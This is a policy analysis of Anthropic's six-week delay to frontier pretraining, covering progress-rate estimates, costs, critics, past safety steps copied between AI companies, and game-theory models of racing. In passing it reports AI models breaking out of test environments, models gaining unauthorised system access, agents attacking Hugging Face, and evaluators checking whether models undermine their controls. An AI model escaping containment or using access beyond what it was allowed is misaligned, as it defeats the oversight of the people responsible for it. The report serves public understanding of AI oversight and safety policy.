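nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. The doubling at Anthropic may therefore be the same one-time gain arriving later. On this account the current pace is real, but it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and there is less reason to expect another doubling soon.

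Whatever the cause of the speedup, at the measured pace of 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in eleven. *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), puts the current trend at 29 index points a year, or a little over three points in six weeks. That is about twice the difference between two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same pretrained model, so it is a modest step rather than a new generation.

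Faster progress also shortens leads. Suppose a rival needs 13 weeks at the old pace to reach Anthropic's current level. If the rival doubles its speed too, it needs only six and a half weeks, and Anthropic's delay would use up nearly the whole lead.

METR's other measurement uses data that OpenAI published in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested how well each model, before reinforcement learning, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code held out of training. The score is log-perplexity, also called loss, and a lower score means better prediction.

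Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.018 in six weeks, which used to take about ten months. By this measure, a rival that keeps pretraining could gain a great deal while Anthropic waits.

But a sevenfold speed-up in loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR acknowledged in a 5 December note that OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two broader capability indexes do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

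Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, since, as Kaplan explains, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

The new rate may not last, either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026. The gains from two years of ordinary research would then have arrived all at once, and the company could have started using computing power that had sat idle for lack of a better method. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation. It fits the timing of the bend well. If it is right, the line should flatten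 again, and extending it through Anthropic's delay would overstate what OpenAI can gain.

The twofold estimate is the better guide to what Anthropic has given up, because it is about Anthropic and measures what finished models can do. The OpenAI figures are more useful as a warning that a rival's pretraining can suddenly improve, which would make a lead of a few weeks unsafe.

### What Anthropic gives up

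Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to protect model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on 19 November. This may be the delay that Amodei announced eleven days later, since the reason and rough length match. But Anthropic didn't name the model either time, so it could also be an earlier delay.

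Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. It hasn't said how much this delay will cost. *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, at $81 billion at the end of October. At that rate, Anthropic brings in about $9 billion in six weeks. It continues to sell its current models during the delay, so it loses only the extra sales that the new model would have brought in. For every $10 billion a year that the model would add, a six-week delay costs about $1.2 billion.

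Some customers may also leave or hesitate. Rojas writes that many of Anthropic's business customers rely on predictable releases to plan their own products, and that OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent updates. In September, after the companies first pledged to slow down, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the idea had already worried some start-ups. These worries predate the delay, and no public evidence yet shows that Anthropic has lost business because of it.

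The computers are probably a smaller loss, because Anthropic can use the chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. It had committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, EconoTimes reports, and presumably has to pay for much of it whether or not a particular run begins. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped outsiders judge how much the company is giving up. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion.

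The staff transfers may cost more. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's acceleration, according to Brinsa. If so, taking more than 100 technical employees off capabilities work could slow the company for much longer than six weeks. Some of those employees will presumably make Anthropic's products safer and more reliable, so the company won't lose all the commercial value of their work.

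Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of these costs. The company sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. On 30 November, the day of the essay, they rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45, as Ortutay reported. The rise added $190 billion to the company's market value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

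정 reports the view that the safety measures increased trust in Anthropic, but also suggests that investors were buying cheaply after the shares had fallen below the offer price the week before. The shares had already gained 10.98 per cent on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). By 9:47 am on Monday in New York they were up another 8.85 per cent, which 金融界 linked to rumours of strong November revenue without mentioning the essay. The Nasdaq rose 1.45 per cent that day. The share price therefore can't show whether investors welcomed, disliked or ignored the delay.

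### The charge that the delay is token or self-serving

Some critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Six weeks is a small fraction of that time. Semblen reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a group that warns about AI risks, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast", and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI.

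In the announcement, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic loses nothing by delaying, but a poor one to the charge that the delay does little to slow AI. When the companies are this close, six weeks is a large loss for Anthropic, but a rival can reach the frontier in its place, so the delay may have almost no effect on the frontier unless rivals match it.

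Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, Archimedes suspected that the delay was a routine gap between training runs and used the word "safety-washing". Heather A. Cam noted that the six-week delay ends around when the new Congress takes its seats, and worried about a "fake out". According to Semblen, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation. If he is right, the company's support for a slowdown is less credible.

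Several better-known accusations predate the delay. In September, Karpf and the Chinese account 锦缎 responded to Amodei's first essay by pointing out that the call for everyone to slow down came from a company in the lead. In that essay, Amodei acknowledged that people already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself). A delay by Anthropic alone answers part of this criticism because it shortens the company's lead instead of protecting it.

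In Anthropic's defense, the commenter RogerDearnaley stressed that it also transferred staff and worked on security, which would be a lot of effort to disguise a routine gap. Another commenter, Afterimage, argued that faking a delay now would sacrifice trust for very little gain, and expected Amodei to deceive people about safety only if superintelligence were a few months away. This gives some reason to believe the November delay is real, but less reason to trust Anthropic when superintelligence is close and honesty would matter most.

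Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's record mixed. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that are hard to see from outside.

RogerDearnaley wrote that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay, which weakens the case that Anthropic made a large sacrifice. OpenAI's two reported halts came to 25 days. If they set back its next model by the same amount, Anthropic's 42-day delay lost it only 17 days against its closest rival. That assumption favors his argument, because a day of halted reinforcement learning may not set a model back as much as a day of postponed pretraining.

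The delay also helps Anthropic protect something it would want to protect anyway, the weights of its best models. They are among its most valuable property, and a company that cared only about profit might postpone a run to keep thieves from copying them. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of selflessness, but the security work is just as useful, since stolen weights would be equally dangerous whatever Anthropic's reasons for guarding them.

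## Have AI companies followed one another's safety steps before?

If Anthropic has only a short lead, its delay will hardly slow frontier AI development unless its rivals match it. AI companies have adopted one another's safety steps at least three times since 2023, including written safety frameworks, restricted releases and outside evaluators. Adopting these steps did not require a company to stop training a model. When a company did halt training, others kept going, at least at first.

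It is hard to tell whether one company is following another. Frontier companies read the same research, deal with the same governments and hire from the same small group of people, so two of them can take the same step within weeks without either having influenced the other.

### The evaluator pledge of September 2026

Amodei pledged embedded evaluators on 12 September, and within a day Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk posted only "Dario is right."

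This is the best evidence that a company can lead by example, because Altman answered quickly and named Amodei. But OpenAI was already moving in this direction. Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks, and METR's investigators had worked on its premises in August after the Hugging Face break-in. He was also promising to extend an existing practice, because OpenAI has supported outside testing of its unreleased models since GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of both companies' models going back to March 2023.

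Both companies took much longer to carry out their pledges than to make them. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI took 65 days, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

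OpenAI's version was also narrower, as its agreements with two of the assessors show:

| Agreement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
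| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information |

Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). At OpenAI, Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that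 none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

These limits matter because an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for. An engineer's casual remark can reveal a problem that isn't in any document. Apollo can publish what it learns in such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

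Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's part, which is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models, looks more like contract work. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

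The difference in publication rights may be smaller in practice. For the November study in which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, METR had agreed to let the company redact any non-public information. The October terms allow fewer redactions. Сизов's examples of what Anthropic can redact are customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's next assessments should show whether outsiders see more under these terms.

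Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI has given its assessors fairly precise questions. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes checking whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them. A narrow study of such a question could be more useful than a general review of the company.

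The US government may deserve part of the credit for the agreements. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic cited both Amodei's essay and the accord when it announced METR's access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's promise. The accord can't explain that promise, which Altman made more than two weeks earlier, but it may explain why OpenAI had signed agreements by November.

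The government's role is clearer for the other companies. In early December, all six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January. The September accord had set no dates. The new pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its pledge by hiring an auditor with far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

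### How safety frameworks spread after 2023

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, though xAI published only a draft.

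The frameworks had the same basic design. Each company named abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, and described what it would do if a model came close to having these abilities. The frameworks differed in their thresholds and in how firmly they committed the company to act. OpenAI's first version allowed it to keep developing a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was below the "Critical" level.

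Anthropic's example probably helped, because it gave its rivals a finished document to adapt and made it awkward for a company that talked about safety to have nothing similar. But Anthropic did not develop the idea alone. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was promoting such policies to AI companies at the time. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

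Example may have been enough to persuade OpenAI to publish a safety framework, but government pressure seems to have been decisive for Meta and xAI, the slowest companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these two, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft as the summit opened. A California law signed in September 2025 then required large frontier developers to publish frameworks.

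In 2023, the most dangerous thresholds still seemed far away, so a company could write a framework promising to stop at one without giving up any training that year. Keeping the promise became difficult only when a model reached that threshold.

### Restricted releases in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model's hacking skill to find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios reported that by mid-August, OpenAI was also giving models to selected partners first. If OpenAI was following Anthropic, it did so within about four months.

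OpenAI didn't need to learn the practice from Anthropic, though, because it had released its GPT-2 model in stages over several months in 2019 for fear of misuse. By 2026 each company also had its own reasons to be careful. A model that can break into well-protected systems exposes its maker to lawsuits and political trouble if criminals get hold of it, whatever its rivals do. Axios noted that both companies were also dealing with a voluntary federal review process whose details were not public.

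The danger was at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Two companies whose models reached that level within months of each other might well have chosen the same precaution independently.

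Restricting a release does cost money. Anthropic did not offer a model of the same class for general use until 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Until then, it gave up sales of the restricted model to everyone outside the programme. But it could keep using that model internally and training the next one, so it did not have to fall behind in research.

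### The pause that nobody joined

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause that would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

The leading companies carried on. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but this seems to have been the company's existing plan. If Altman had called that gap a pause, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI had changed its plans, and some commenters now have the same doubt about Anthropic's delay.

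No leading company went first. The letter came from a nonprofit and asked everyone to stop together, so each company could wait for the others. The episode therefore suggests that an outside appeal could not start a pause, but it is weaker evidence that rivals would have ignored a company that had already begun one.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the behaviours that worry researchers, so he thinks extra time is far more valuable now.

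He is persuasive about laboratory research, since nobody in 2023 could have studied the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. But the letter also asked companies to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, audited by independent outside experts, and that work did not have to wait for dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there were still no standards for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. A six-month pause in 2023 might have allowed work on such rules to start earlier.

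If Amodei is right that a pause was pointless at the time, the companies' refusal is weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause they considered useful. But he led one of those companies, and it had a commercial interest in continuing.

### Anthropic and OpenAI's August halt

OpenAI provided a better test when it stopped some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, because this time a leading company had gone first and its closest rival had to decide whether to do the same.

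OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had paused some internal work on Astra. A week later, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its new report, according to Axios. OpenAI announced its wider halt four days later.

Anthropic's answer was partly reasonable. OpenAI had stopped its models because they had broken out of a test environment, and a company whose models had not done so had less need to stop. But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Axios reported that they did not technically escape, since the connection was already open. That distinction has more to do with the test environment than with how the models behaved once they were online.

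OpenAI had reasons to stop that did not apply equally to Anthropic, which helps explain why the companies acted differently while facing similar risks. Forlini reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

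Anthropic soon changed its position, and by early September it too had paused parts of its training. On 12 September, less than a month after Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. By the end of November he had announced the pretraining delay.

Anthropic may therefore have followed OpenAI, several weeks later. It may equally have responded to its own incidents, its staff or the rapid improvement of its models. Amodei attributed the November delay to a higher internal standard and did not credit OpenAI's halt. If Anthropic did follow OpenAI, the lag suggests that a rival that dismisses Anthropic's delay in the first week may still slow down a few months later.

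### What companies copy, and what they don't

One explanation for this record is that companies copy steps that are cheap, visible and useful to them more readily than steps that cost them time. The five cases mostly fit:

| Step | Response | Training time it required | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI promised to match within a day and signed narrower agreements by 16 November | None | Recent incidents, White House Accord |
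| Safety frameworks, September 2023 | OpenAI in 3 months, Google DeepMind in 8, Meta and xAI in about 17 | None at first | ARC Evals, summit deadlines |
| Restricted releases, April 2026 | OpenAI by mid-August | None | Similar capabilities, legal risk |
| Letter asking for a pause, March 2023 | No leading company paused | At least six months | No company went first; models were weak |
| OpenAI's training halt, August 2026 | Anthropic declined at first, then paused parts of its training | Two weeks or more | OpenAI's own incident and framework |

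Evaluators are cheap for companies of this size. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. For Anthropic, that minimum is $200 million a year, less than one day's revenue at the rate it had reached by the end of October. A six-week delay to a model that would bring in $10 billion a year would cost more than the full $1 billion.

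Evaluators can also find flaws before customers or attackers do, and they give a company something to show regulators. A halt protects a company from its own models too, but its rivals can keep improving theirs.

The record isn't enough to tell whether cost or visibility has more effect on whether rivals copy a safety step, because the halts were both expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Restricted releases come closest to separating the two, because they also cost sales but were easy to see. OpenAI adopted them despite the lost sales, which suggests that companies will accept some commercial loss as long as they can keep training, although OpenAI may just have been protecting itself.

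Five cases are also a small sample, and most of the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI have most clearly taken safety steps when a government set a deadline. Their past behaviour offers little evidence that Anthropic's example would lead them to match its delay.

OpenAI's framework is the strongest evidence that safety steps can matter even if they demand little when adopted. OpenAI wrote it soon after Anthropic's, when promising to stop at a distant threshold required almost no sacrifice. Nearly three years later, OpenAI stopped work on Astra as it approached that threshold. If Anthropic's example influenced the framework, it also contributed indirectly to a real slowdown at its main rival. But such promises last only as long as companies are willing to keep them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time of the August halt, and Anthropic has withdrawn its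 own pledge to pause.

The pretraining delay is the step Amodei announced in November that most resembles those rivals have been slow to copy. The 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research looks easier to adopt, since a company can keep training and selling during those two weeks. But outsiders would find the wait hard to check, so it is a less attractive way to earn public trust. In Lifland's modelling, the wait slows AI considerably more than the training delay does, so rivals that copied only the wait could still slow frontier AI more than if they had each postponed one training run.

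## Why would a rival follow, and why might it press ahead?

A rival that matches Anthropic's delay gives up a chance to overtake it. If the rival presses ahead instead, the most capable AI may arrive about as soon as it would have without Anthropic's delay. The rival's choice depends on how much it values a lead compared with extra time for safety work, and on what it expects other companies to do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to separate these two factors.

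### Two games with one difference

Suppose Anthropic and one rival are evenly matched, and each decides whether to delay its next training run by six weeks. If both continue, nothing changes, and each scores 0. If only one delays, the other reaches the next level of capability on schedule, so the frontier doesn't slow. The company that continues gains a lead worth 3, and the one that delays loses 3. If both delay, neither gains a lead, but both get six more weeks to make their models safe before the frontier advances.

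The two games below differ only in how much those weeks are worth. The numbers are illustrations, with Anthropic's payoff first in each pair.

| Anthropic | Rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Delays | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Delays | Continues | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Continues | Delays | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| Continues | Continues | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra time is worth 2. If Anthropic delays, its rival gets 2 by delaying and 3 by continuing. If Anthropic continues, the rival gets -3 by delaying and 0 by continuing. Continuing is better for the rival in both cases, and the same is true for Anthropic. So both continue and get 0, although each would get 2 if both delayed.

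In the assurance game, the extra time is worth 5. If Anthropic delays, the rival now gets 5 by delaying and only 3 by continuing, so each company prefers to delay if the other does. A company should still continue if its rival continues.

In the assurance game, a delay by Anthropic alone can therefore start cooperation. Once the rival has seen the delay, it would get 5 by delaying too and 3 by continuing, so it delays. If Anthropic can foresee this, it has good reason to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would get 2 by delaying and 3 by continuing, so it continues and Anthropic loses 3.

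This assumes that the rival believes the delay is real. Suppose instead that it gives probability p to the delay being real. In the assurance game, delaying is then worth 5p − 3(1 − p) on average and continuing is worth 3p, so the rival should delay only if p is above 60 per cent. A rival would have a lower p if it wondered, as some LessWrong commenters did, whether Anthropic was describing a routine gap between training runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, p makes no difference, because the rival does better by continuing even if it is certain that Anthropic has delayed.

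More rivals make assurance harder. If a company has four rivals close behind it, and each independently has an 88 per cent chance of delaying, the chance that all four delay is about 60 per cent. But a short delay needs fewer partners than a long one, because a developer that is six months behind can't take the lead during a six-week delay.

### How to tell which game the companies are in

Public support for slowing down is poor evidence of whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a company in either game would express it. In both games, each company benefits when its rival delays, so it can praise Anthropic's delay without giving anything up. Each company also prefers a joint delay to no delay. The July letter, Altman's support for pacing and Musk's "Dario is right" are therefore consistent with either game.

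Asking the government for help doesn't show which game the companies are in either. Critics of the July letter objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). But in a prisoner's dilemma, a sensible company would ask for this, since only a rule that binds everyone can raise their payoffs from 0 to 2. A company in an assurance game might ask for the same rule because it doesn't trust its rivals.

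The games differ in what a company does once it is confident that its rival has delayed. If a company postponed a pretraining run soon after outsiders confirmed Anthropic's delay, with no incident of its own to explain the decision, that would be strong evidence of an assurance game. A company could also promise in advance to delay if named rivals do, and let evaluators check whether it kept the promise. It would be evidence of a prisoner's dilemma if a company accepted that Anthropic had really delayed and then brought its own run forward.

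No outsider has confirmed Anthropic's delay, so a rival that continues training in January may do so because it doubts the delay is real. Companies may also value a joint delay differently. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they mean it, a safer frontier would matter a great deal to OpenAI. Zuckerberg thinks each laboratory already has enough reason to train safely, so he presumably sees little extra benefit in a joint delay. If OpenAI expected Meta to continue and thought Meta was close enough to overtake it, OpenAI might continue too, even though it would prefer that everyone delayed.

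### Racing to the Precipice

Companies also choose how careful to be, and they may gradually cut precautions as rivals get closer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of race.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

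A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the teams settle on a safety level of μ / (e × number of teams), capped at 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is higher. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, also capped at 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

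The table applies their formulas to a race with full enmity and μ = 2, in which the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

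Adding teams increases the danger in every row. More surprisingly, the risk with two teams rises from zero to 42 per cent as they learn how capable they both are. A leader that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions until the competitor has nothing to gain by cutting its own, which it has less reason to do if it doesn't know about the competitor. Reducing enmity lowers the risk, which falls from 42 per cent to 23 for two fully informed teams if e falls to 0.5.

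Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

The percentages are not forecasts for Anthropic and its rivals, because the model has one finish line and one prize, and its teams can't negotiate or respond when a rival becomes more careful. Real companies release AI models every few months and can change course. But the leader's formula describes Anthropic's difficulty quite well, because a company with a small lead can add only a little caution before someone passes it.

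AI companies have begun to publish more about their progress. OpenAI's pretraining scores and METR's study of Anthropic help rivals work out how close the race is, which in this model usually makes it more dangerous. News that a rival has slowed down reveals its caution rather than its capability, and in the assurance game that knowledge makes cooperation possible. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a training run had not started without revealing how good the company's models are. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy about capability can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

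### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies could cooperate and still compete on everything else.

They use the same kind of two-company game as above and identify five things that make a company more willing to cooperate. Trust corresponds to the probability p, and the other four correspond to payoffs in the table of the two games:

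- **High trust:** the company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** both gain more when both cooperate. This is the 2 or the 5.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't. This is the −3.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains less by taking advantage of the other's cooperation. This is the 3.
- **Shared downside:** both are worse off if neither cooperates. This is the 0, which would become negative.

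A rival would risk fairly little by matching Anthropic's delay. If it then found that everyone else had carried on, it would have lost six weeks rather than a year. AI companies probably also have more to lose from each other's accidents than they used to, since another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could bring lawsuits and new rules for the whole industry.

Trust is weaker. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Anthropic's delay is neither very predictable nor verifiable so far, because the company hasn't published a test for ending it. A rival deciding in December whether to postpone a training run can't tell whether Anthropic will start in January or wait until spring.

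The hardest factor to overcome is the advantage a rival could gain by pressing ahead. Askell and colleagues write that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, because each has more to gain by exploiting the other's caution and so trusts the other less. Amodei says the leading American companies are this close. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, a small lead could also grow by itself, which would make pressing ahead even more tempting.

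But being first may be worth less than companies think. Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Some studies they cite find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Financial plans matter too, because a company selling shares has a stronger reason to show investors a new model quickly. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, so it may find a six-week delay easier to accept now than during a sale.

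Repetition can also encourage cooperation, because frontier companies face this choice with every new model, and one that exploits a rival's delay now can expect less restraint later. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above is repeated, and each company delays in every round until the other fails to, then never delays again. A company gets 2 in every round if it cooperates, but 3 once and 0 afterwards if it continues alone. Cooperation is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three.

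That reasoning holds only if there will be another round that matters. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances very fast, the race becomes more like a game played only once, and companies have less reason to cooperate. Amodei wants companies to slow down because AI is advancing so fast, but the same speed could persuade a rival that the next few training runs will decide everything.

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the loss of customers make unsafe products costly. They also compare two voluntary safety programmes, one in the American chemical industry and one in nuclear power. The nuclear programme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. This suggests that rivals will be more likely to match Anthropic's delay,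 and keep matching it, if they expect a regulator to require something similar later.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei thinks a company can change its rivals' incentives without a regulator. This is the idea behind his "Race to the Top", which he explains in the November essay mainly in terms of hiring.

Amodei writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which he calls X, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers, who can prefer a supplier that follows X, and with reporters, who can ask other companies why they don't follow it.

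In the game, this reduces what a rival gains by continuing alone. Suppose a rival would lose good recruits and some customers, together worth 2 points, by continuing while Anthropic delays. Its payoff from continuing would fall from 3 to 1, less than the 2 it would get by delaying. If Anthropic faces the same pressure, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Talent is scarce enough for this to be plausible, and more than a thousand employees at AI companies signed the July letter. But Amodei doesn't name a company that changed its behaviour in this way, or the practice it adopted. Hiring is also a slow way to influence a decision about a six-week delay, because a company's next run may be half finished by the time enough candidates have turned it down. And some of the most sought-after researchers may prefer to work where the next big run is starting on time.

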